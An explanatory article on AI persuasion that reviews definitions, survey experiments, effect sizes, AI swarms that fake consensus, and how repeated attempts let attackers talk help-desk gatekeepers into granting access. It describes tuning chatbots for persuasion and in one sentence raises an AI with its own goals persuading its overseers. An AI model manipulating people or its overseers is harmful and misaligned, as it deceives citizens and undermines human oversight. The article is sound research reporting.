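# Large-scale AI persuasion as a threat to democratic debate and to the people who guard secure systems

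## What AI persuasion is and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. The AI is usually a chatbot or another program that writes text, and the people may be voters, customers, donors or employees. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use such programs to hold text conversations with the public.

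Worries about AI persuasion concern two groups in particular. Citizens of a democracy need to weigh arguments for themselves, and cheap, effective persuasion in the hands of a few companies or governments could distort their judgment. Gatekeepers, the people who control access to a computer system, a payment, a building or a body of code, need to refuse improper requests, and a persuasive enough program might talk them into agreeing. Whether AI is that persuasive in practice is an empirical question. Some of the disagreement about it is only apparent, because people use the same words in different senses and quote figures that measure different things.

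### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

AI researchers commonly define persuasion broadly, as any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. A used-car salesman is trying to persuade you to buy a car whatever methods he uses, short of force.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener is free to examine and reject. The seller does this when he hands over the service records and suggests that you bring a mechanic. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. If the seller keeps mentioning how much of his Saturday he has given up, until you feel too guilty to walk away, he is manipulating you.

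Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. It doesn't require a lie. A seller who winds back a car's odometer and lets the buyer read it has deceived the buyer. A false belief about who is speaking also counts, as when an operator presents a chatbot as a human.

Philosophers have not agreed on what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds clear cases that each misses. One influential theory, for example, defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits misdirection well but not nagging or guilt trips, whose targets usually know exactly what is going on.

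The word "deliberately" in the definition of deception causes a different problem, because researchers dispute whether a computer program can intend anything. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, avoid this dispute by looking at behaviour. They describe a program as strategically deceptive if it generally produces true statements but produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them, and as merely unreliable if it produces falsehoods haphazardly. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition that investigators can similarly test, by changing what goes into the system and observing whether its behaviour changes. In many practical cases the question hardly arises, because the intention is that of the human operator who wrote the instructions.

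Manipulation is harder to distinguish from rational persuasion when everything the speaker says is true. Suppose the seller tells you about the new tyres and the low fuel consumption but doesn't mention the gearbox. Jones and Bergen give this selective use of facts as their example of where there is "no bright line". Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that selecting facts this way can be manipulation even if the speaker sincerely believes the conclusion. In his example, Anna, who is pro-choice, discusses abortion with Bob and withholds some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong view. Breakey holds that she manipulates Bob, since he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold anything.

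On this account, much depends on what the listener expects. People know that lawyers, politicians and salespeople give one side of a case, and can look elsewhere for the other, so a car seller's one-sided pitch may be acceptable if he doesn't lie. They may not expect this of a chatbot that they use as an assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that helped with everyday tasks but had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. Ordinary customers of a company that did the same would not have that warning, even if every argument were accurate.

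Because the categories have no sharp boundaries, most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, without determining how much of it was manipulative. Even Akbulut and colleagues, who set out to study manipulation, call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because manipulative and non-manipulative influence may both have contributed to the changes.

### Language models, prompts and post-training

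These studies use language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation.

A prompt is the set of instructions a model works from. A chatbot's operator writes a system prompt, which users usually don't see. In a persuasion experiment, the prompt can be very short. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the basic prompt "Be as persuasive as you can" with others, including ones that called for storytelling or for facts and evidence.

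Post-training is further training of a finished model to shape how it behaves. Companies use it to make models helpful and polite, but Hackenburg and colleagues used it to make them persuasive. In one method, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. In the other, they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Post-training takes data and some technical skill, unlike prompting, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do.

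### The standard experiment

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised survey experiments. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is typical except for its size, with almost 77,000 participants in the UK.

The researchers recruit people through a website that pays them to take part in research. Participants read a consent form, which mentions that they may talk with an AI, and answer questions about themselves. The computer picks a political issue at random for each of them. They rate their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and briefly explain their view. The computer then randomly assigns them either to a treatment group, which talks with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, or to a control group, which does not. In this study the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Straight afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again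 and then receives a debrief. The researchers then compare the two groups' answers.

Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. Because chance decides who talks to the persuasive chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation is the likely reason. A control group is necessary because people's answers change even without persuasion. They may read the question more carefully the second time, or change their minds because they had to explain themselves.

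What the control group does affects what the result means. In the 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so both groups talked to a chatbot but only one heard a case for the political stance. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their results show what a conversation adds to reading such arguments. The two sets of results measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

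The design has weak points. If a pushy chatbot annoys people and they quit, those who remain may be the easiest to persuade. In the 2025 study, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, and the main results held. A control group also can't fully rule out that participants are being polite, because people who have just heard nine minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers are looking for.

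A cheaper approach is to show people a message and ask how persuasive it seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn against this because earlier research found that such ratings rarely correlate with how much a message shifts opinions.

### Calculating a treatment effect

Suppose that 2,000 people take part in an experiment like this, half in each group, with the following invented results on the 0 to 100 scale:

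| Group | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 60 |
| Neutral conversation | 50 | 52 |

The treatment effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, or 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points. The treated group rose by 10 points, but the control group shows that 2 of those points would have come without any persuasion. Percentage points are different from percent, so a rise from 40% to 45% is five percentage points but a 12.5 percent increase.

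Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the standard deviation here is 25, roughly two thirds of people are typically within 25 points of the average, and the effect is 8 / 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. On an issue where people agree more closely and the standard deviation is 16, the same 8 points would be 0.5 standard deviations.

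The estimate also has a margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5.8 to 10.2. Researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first answer, since people who start out in favour mostly end up in favour. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to about 6.7 to 9.3. Adding participants also narrows it, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so studies of very small effects need thousands of participants.

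An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved 80 points and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 8 percent of people changed sides. To measure how many did, researchers have to convert the scale into a yes-or-no question and count supporters, which can produce a very different number. At the end of their study, Velez and colleagues gave some participants one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations on a three-question index, or 0.49 points on its five-point scale. When they treated one of the questions as a hypothetical vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. This was partly because they counted neutral answers as votes against, so moving one step from "neutral" to "support" added a vote.

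### Effect, reach, durability and action

The treatment effect in a survey experiment applies to people who receive the message and doesn't measure reach, the share of the intended audience that receives it. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between receiving a message and then deciding whether to accept it. A survey experiment ensures that participants receive the message by paying them for their attention. If a campaign's chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 8 points, but only one in a hundred of its targets ever does, the average effect across all targets is 0.08 points.

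Field experiments therefore often report two figures. If researchers assign people to a persuasive chatbot, only half of them hear its argument, and opinion in the whole assigned group moves by 4 points, then the effect of assignment is 4 points. If the other half were unaffected, the effect on those reached is 4 / 0.5 = 8 points. The first figure is closer to what the persuader gets for the effort, and the second describes how strong the message is.

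Durability is how much of the effect remains weeks or months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the 2025 study after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower university fees that US states charge their residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later, so more than a third of the effect lasted. On their broader index of three questions, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 scale points, so more than half of it lasted. A statement that persuasion "fades by half" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how persuasion was measured.

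Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions and counted only those who submitted their name and email address on a separate website. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Opinion studies are therefore a poor basis for predicting action. This matters especially for gatekeepers, because an attacker only needs an employee to reset a password or approve a payment, whether or not the employee is convinced of anything in the long run.

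### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Controlled experiments provide the best evidence that a conversation caused a change, but they pay participants for their attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. Survey experiments could also understate the risk. Velez and colleagues point out that participants have one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a commercial chatbot may have detailed information about its users and talk to them every day.

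Field experiments also assign participants at random, but in settings closer to ordinary life. They are expensive and slow, and each one usually covers a single issue and a single chatbot, so it is hard to know how far the results generalise.

Observing real campaigns shows what political operatives and governments do with AI, and sometimes how many people saw the material. But there is normally no control group, so it is very difficult to tell what the audience would have believed if they had not seen it.

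Security tests directly measure what people do when researchers or hired testers try to trick them into granting access. The tests are staged, and the action is often minor, such as clicking on a link. An employee who clicks may still refuse a more serious request, such as transferring a million dollars.

Reported cases of fraud and intrusion involve real stakes, but they include only attempts that someone noticed and chose to disclose. It is also often unclear whether the attacker used AI or would have failed without it.

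## The argument that persuasive AI threatens public debate and human gatekeepers

The worry about AI persuasion combines two arguments with a common starting point. Persuading people one at a time used to take a great deal of human labour, and AI can do it for very little money. The argument about public debate goes roughly like this:

1. AI makes skilled advocacy cheap.
2. A single operator can aim it at millions of people at once and adapt it to each of them.
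3. Citizens often can't tell who is speaking to them or whether the claims they hear are true.
4. Public opinion will therefore depend more and more on whoever controls the AI systems.

The argument about gatekeepers is shorter on politics and longer on probability:

1. Access to many secure systems depends on a person's judgement, such as that of a help-desk worker who can reset passwords.
2. AI lets an attacker approach many such people, many times, at little cost.
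3. The attacker usually needs only one of them to agree.
4. An attacker can therefore expect to get in even if almost everyone refuses.

Neither argument requires AI to persuade better than people do, because a chatbot of average skill would still be cheap to run and would not tire. Both arguments become stronger if AI also persuades better than human experts, as some experiments suggest.

People concerned about AI risks were making versions of both arguments before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their writing was openly speculative. They imagined AI companions and assistants that people would talk to for months and come to trust like a friend, though they mostly expected gradual change rather than sudden mass brainwashing.

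In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI treated the threats to public debate and to human gatekeepers as one concern. It listed persuasion as one of four categories of potentially catastrophic risk and included tests of social engineering in that category. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for "extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy", among other things. In April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now relies on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

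### Cheap advocacy and scarce attention

Political campaigns already talk to voters one at a time, but every conversation takes a canvasser's time. If a canvasser earns £15 an hour and has four good conversations in that hour, a million conversations would cost £3.75 million in wages alone. A chatbot could hold them for a few pence each, all on the same evening if the voters were willing.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI made the same point about persuasion in general. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. Even a model only as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece would be like "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

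In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside listed further advantages. A program can draft many replies and choose the most persuasive, as some of the chatbots in the 2025 UK study later did. It doesn't get tired or lose patience. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise more may not see the patient again for months, while a chatbot can check in as often as is useful. A program can also talk to millions of people directly, without waiting for ideas to spread by word of mouth, so Burtell and Woodside feared that it could shift mass opinion faster than political institutions could cope with.

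They also gave reasons why AI might be a weaker persuader. It has no body language or first-hand experience, so its restaurant review is less convincing than one by somebody who ate there. People may also distrust it because they distrust the company or government behind it. Some of these disadvantages have shrunk since 2023, because AI can now imitate human voices and faces. An operator can avoid the distrust altogether by hiding that a machine is writing.

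A more serious difficulty is that messages must still reach an audience, however little they cost to produce. In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them. The success of mass persuasion can therefore depend more on how many people see the messages than on how skillfully they are written.

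In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran fake social media accounts, posted material aimed at American voters. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of this content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They present the campaign as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI can help overcome. But a shortage of readers would explain the results just as well. If most of the posts went to the same small group of users, ten times as many posts might only have reached the same people ten times as often.

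### Fabricated consensus

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to change what such campaigns can do, as well as what they cost. Their January 2026 article in *Science* describes malicious AI swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and remember past conversations. The accounts work towards a shared goal but vary what they write and adjust to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

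Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated scripted messages on a schedule, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of AI accounts that varied their slang and posting times would be harder to spot. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* compares a swarm to "a coordinated social organism", whereas earlier networks were more like a megaphone.

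The most distinctive danger is fabricated consensus, which Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus. People form opinions partly from what others seem to think, and a swarm can make a view look more common than it is. For example, 30 residents might be discussing a housing development on a local forum, with 10 in favour and 20 against. If an operator adds 70 invented residents, all in favour and each with a plausible job, family and writing style, support appears to be 80 percent, although it is 33 percent among the real residents. The invented residents don't have to make a good argument or say anything false about the development, because the deception is about who is speaking.

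Burtell and Woodside raised a simpler version of this concern in 2023. People already misjudge how widely opinions are held, and the Chinese government is thought to recruit people to post supportive comments, a practice known as astroturfing. Automation would make astroturfing much cheaper. People often conform to the views of those around them, but Burtell and Woodside doubted that people would conform to a chatbot's views in a private conversation. A swarm avoids this problem by posing as members of their community.

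Fabricated consensus also makes a group less likely to find the right answer. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but if they all copy a single source that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be no more accurate than that source. A swarm makes one source look like many, so readers may give it as much weight as many independent opinions.

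Schroeder and colleagues say the routes to harm they identify are conditional, and expect the harm to be greatest where platforms reward coordinated messages without checking where they come from. People may also move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging. It suggests that the most plausible near-term threat is a hybrid, in which AI provides scale and people provide cultural knowledge, credibility and strategic judgement. A convincing campaign would then still need some skilled staff, so it would cost more than running the software alone.

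### Vigilance and the truth of what AI says

How serious these threats are depends on how easily people are fooled. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) thinks some of the fears are exaggerated. Drawing on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, McKenna argues that humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This would help explain why propaganda and advertising usually have small effects, and it may limit how persuasive any technology can become.

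That kind of vigilance depends on signs of a speaker's motives. A voter who opens the door to a canvasser with a party badge knows what the canvasser wants. Readers of the housing forum have no such sign, because the invented residents seem to share their interests.

People also seem to be bad at noticing false claims in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims that persuaders made and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between participants' answers and the share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This evidence is worrying, but the participants had little at stake. People may check claims more carefully when deciding whether to hand over their savings than when researchers are paying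 them to chat about a policy.

The psychologist Tom Stafford sees the same field of research as good news. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he stresses that the chatbots in two large experiments persuaded people mainly with evidence and arguments, and that psychological tricks worked less well. He compares chatbots to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without being able to persuade everyone of whatever they liked. If chatbots start to spread falsehoods, he expects people to stop trusting them and the chatbots to lose their power to persuade.

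Stafford's argument works best for a well-known product whose maker has a reputation to protect. The operator of a swarm can abandon a discredited account and create another. The argument also depends on readers finding out that they were misled. You will know by the end of the day if a chatbot gave you the wrong train time, but you may never find out that it gave you the wrong number of asylum applications.

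Hackenburg and colleagues note that whether persuasive AI leaves citizens better informed also depends on what it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others far less so. A chatbot that gets four claims in five right would improve on a leaflet that gets three in five right, but not on a good newspaper. People who receive a rapid stream of claims, even true ones, may also be unable to work out which matter.

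Greater suspicion can also do harm. If forum members learn that many other members are fake, they may start to ignore the real ones or accuse them of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators of fake accounts might even welcome exposure, because the confusion would serve them as well as a successful deception.

### Who gains the influence

Even honest persuasion could be a problem if too few people control it. McKenna chooses a favourable case, in which AI offers genuine evidence and reasons for conclusions its operators believe. McKenna sees nothing irrational in being persuaded by a good argument, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot.

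Persuasive AI could skew the overall supply of arguments, which McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. No one can think of them all, so people depend on one another, and on institutions such as newspapers and universities, to provide a reasonably representative selection. McKenna compares AI to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece with a reputation for arguing any side for a fee. A company with an unlimited supply of artificial Sophists could crowd out everyone else. If there are ten good arguments for a new tax and ten against it, and a voter hears nine for and one against, the voter will get a badly distorted picture even if every argument they hear is sound.

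Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish two ways influence could become concentrated. Well-funded users, such as large companies, parties and governments, could get the best systems and use them most. Burtell and Woodside similarly expected influence to shift towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise, and those facing the fewest legal restrictions. The companies that supply the models could also gain influence, even if every user had equal access. In a referendum, for example, both campaigns might pay for the same model, and its developer could favour one of them by deciding which arguments the model will refuse to make.

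There are good replies to both concerns. Cheap persuasion may be worth more to a small charity that could never afford canvassers than to a large party that already employs hundreds. And a campaign that objects to one company's restrictions can download and run an open model instead. As early as 2023, Burtell and Woodside noted that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, on rented computers for less than $20 an hour. McKenna's picture of a market that only a handful of companies can enter is therefore too simple.

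However, the developer of an open model can't cut off a fraudster or a foreign influence operation, just as it can't tilt a referendum by restricting the model. People who fear powerful AI companies more than criminals and hostile states will want persuasive models to be widely available, and those with the opposite priority will want them restricted.

Competition between rivals might also limit the damage. Stafford expects that anyone AI persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. These efforts offset each other only if the two sides are fairly well matched. Suppose each side's chatbot moves the people it talks to by 8 points, but one side reaches 30 percent of voters and the other reaches 10 percent. If the effects add up, average opinion moves by 0.3 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.6 points towards the side with more reach.

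Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Social media tends to reward content that provokes outrage and fear, which manipulators readily supply. Well-meaning groups also have ethical objections to inventing people or exploiting emotions, so they would compete without some of the most effective methods. These are plausible reasons to expect an imbalance, but they don't establish how large it would be.

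Rules about acceptable persuasion could themselves cause conflict. McKenna imagines a public health agency that uses chatbots to encourage people to take a new vaccine. A rule might allow this as long as the claims are true and the agency means well. But people who distrust the vaccine will dispute both points, and may come to distrust the technology too.

### Average effects and rare successes

An election and a break-in require very different amounts of persuasion. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a two-party election. One party's chatbot talks to 1 percent of them, and 2 percent of those people, or 2,000 voters, switch to that party. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. That would change the result only in an extremely close election. If the chatbot talked to every voter, the margin would change by 4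 points, which could decide many elections. In both cases, the result depends on the average effect across the whole electorate.

An attacker who wants to get into a computer system isn't interested in the average. Suppose that each attempt to trick a help-desk worker into resetting a password succeeds with the same probability as before, 0.02. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a hundred of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

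1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent.

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each request needs a second person's approval, and an attacker must deceive the two people independently, the chance of success per request falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Over a hundred requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9996^100, or about 4 percent.

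These figures are illustrative, and in practice the attempts are often not independent. The table shows how much this can matter.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Each attempt independently has a 2% chance | 87% |
| Two people must approve, and the attacker has an independent 2% chance with each | 4% |
| Two people must approve, but once the first agrees, the second does so half the time | 63% |
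| Half of organisations are immune, and attempts on the others have a 4% chance | 49% |
| Each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a report that ends the attack | 29% |

The two-person rule loses most of its value if the second person trusts the first and approves without checking. It also offers less protection if the attacker can try to persuade each person separately. If the attacker has a 0.87 chance of persuading each person in a hundred independent attempts, and the first approval stays valid until the second is obtained, the chance of getting both is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 75 percent.

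Other kinds of dependence help the defender. Some organisations may have software that won't let staff reset a password without proof of identity, so a hundred attempts there will fail for the same reason as the first. The average chance per attempt in the fourth row is still 2 percent, but many of the attempts target organisations where they can't succeed. In the last row, the attacker has to succeed before any employee reports a suspicious call. Sending a thousand messages instead of a hundred barely improves the attacker's odds, because someone will almost certainly have reported the attack within the first hundred.

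### What protects a gatekeeper

Several of the reassuring points about public debate are much less reassuring for security. Most votes are safe if most people are vigilant, but one careless employee may be enough to compromise a company. Suppose that training cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds then falls from 87 to 18 percent. But if AI lets the attacker make a thousand attempts for what a hundred used to cost, the chance goes back up to about 86 percent.

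A rival persuader also cannot easily undo the damage once a gatekeeper has been deceived. A voter who believes a false claim may later hear a good rebuttal, but a company that pays a fraudulent invoice may never get its money back. AI's use of facts to persuade offers little reassurance here, because a help-desk worker needs to know only whether the caller is really an employee.

The most reliable protection may be to leave less to individual judgement. If a clerk always has to call a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, it matters much less how convincing an email requesting the change is. Most organisations can't do this everywhere, because employees lose phones and forget passwords, and somebody has to be able to let them back in. Every additional check also delays honest requests, which are usually far more common than fraudulent ones, so managers have a reason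 to allow exceptions.

A related worry is that an AI system with goals of its own could persuade the people whose job is to oversee it.

The repeated-attempts calculation fits some attackers much better than others. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can try one person at each of a hundred companies. Those people mostly don't know each other, and a report at one company may not reach the rest in time, so it is reasonable to treat the attempts as roughly independent. An attacker targeting one particular laboratory may find only three or four people who can grant access. They probably work together, and anyone who has turned away one strange caller will be more suspicious of the next.

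## Experiments on how far a conversation shifts political opinions

The threats to public debate and to gatekeepers both depend on how much a persuasive conversation can change someone's mind. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for political opinions and conspiracy theories. In the main experiments, the average shift after a few minutes with a chatbot ranged from about 2 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

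### Conspiracy beliefs

This line of research began with belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought was almost impossible to change. On a popular view, people hold these beliefs to meet a psychological need, such as certainty or control, so evidence won't change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested that the evidence people had been given was too general. A committed believer often knows dozens of details about a theory, and a standard leaflet answers only a few of them.

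Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, the model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them the theory was wrong. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral topic. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

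Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first of two studies, and by 12.3 points more in the second, larger study. About 27 percent of treated participants in the first study ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Even people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world moved by about 6 points. Two months later, the effect had not measurably shrunk.

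In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the two headline results are unchanged. Belief still fell by about 20 percent, and the effect still lasted for two months.

Later experiments generally found smaller effects than the original studies, which found 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attack was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations. One plausible reason for the smaller effect is that few facts were available so soon after the event.

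The best single figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory (November 2026), Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's regularly updated review of randomised trials. Velez and colleagues report that the review found an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is well under half of the first result, but still large for one short conversation.

### The British experiments

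In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested ordinary political persuasion on a much larger scale, using 19 language models and 707 positions on British political issues, from healthcare to national security. Their three experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participants.

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Among people who initially disagreed with that side, the average shift was 15.2 points. Part of the difference arises because somebody who starts at 90 can move up by at most 10.

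Talking to a chatbot shifted people's opinions more than reading a message it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, shifted readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted opinions by about 3 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6.

A month after the conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained, which is 3 or 4 points if the initial shift was about 9. The effect of such conversations on conspiracy beliefs did not fade in this way. This may be because people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from all sides, while few hear anyone defend the conspiracy theory they believe in.

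### Post-training, prompts and model size

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made chatbots more persuasive. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. Using larger models or giving the chatbot personal information about the listener added less.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
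| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of the basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |

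Two methods of post-training for persuasion were tested. Training models to imitate successful conversations made little difference. It worked better to have a scoring model, trained on 56,283 conversations, pick the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies at every turn.

This kind of selection works only if the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness is normally distributed, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect scoring model would add that much at each turn. If the model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with actual persuasiveness, the gain falls to about 0.5 standard deviations. If the drafts are half as varied, the gain in persuasion also halves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the method did less for commercial models because their replies are more alike.

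Selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The researchers conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

The scoring model, however, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would have to build the scoring model from an open model too, and the researchers didn't test how well that would work. Money would be less of an obstacle, because a political party or government could easily afford to pay for the participants' time. At nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid in their later study of petitions, 56,283 conversations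 would cost about £100,000.

The effect of model size was less straightforward. To isolate it, the researchers gave a range of open models the same general training for conversation. Among these, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, size and persuasiveness were not reliably related. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), which are both thought to be considerably larger.

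The trend across all the models implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added slightly more, apparently without making the model bigger. Outsiders don't know what those changes were. They may not have been intended to affect persuasion, so a company could make its chatbot more persuasive without meaning to.

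The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings looked most persuasive. On average, participants in those conversations moved 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed moved 26.1 points.

### Why facts persuade

The experiments tested eight prompts. Among the strategies were storytelling, moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's existing values, such as loyalty or fairness, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. The most persuasive prompt was simply an instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. However,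 prompts similar to the one for facts have since made some newer models less persuasive.

The researchers then counted fact-checkable claims, such as "rents rose by 9 percent last year", whether or not they were true. Prompts that produced more of these claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

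The 500 most persuasive conversations fit this pattern fairly well. They contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conversations. At 0.3 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would add about 5 points. The actual difference was 6.5 points.

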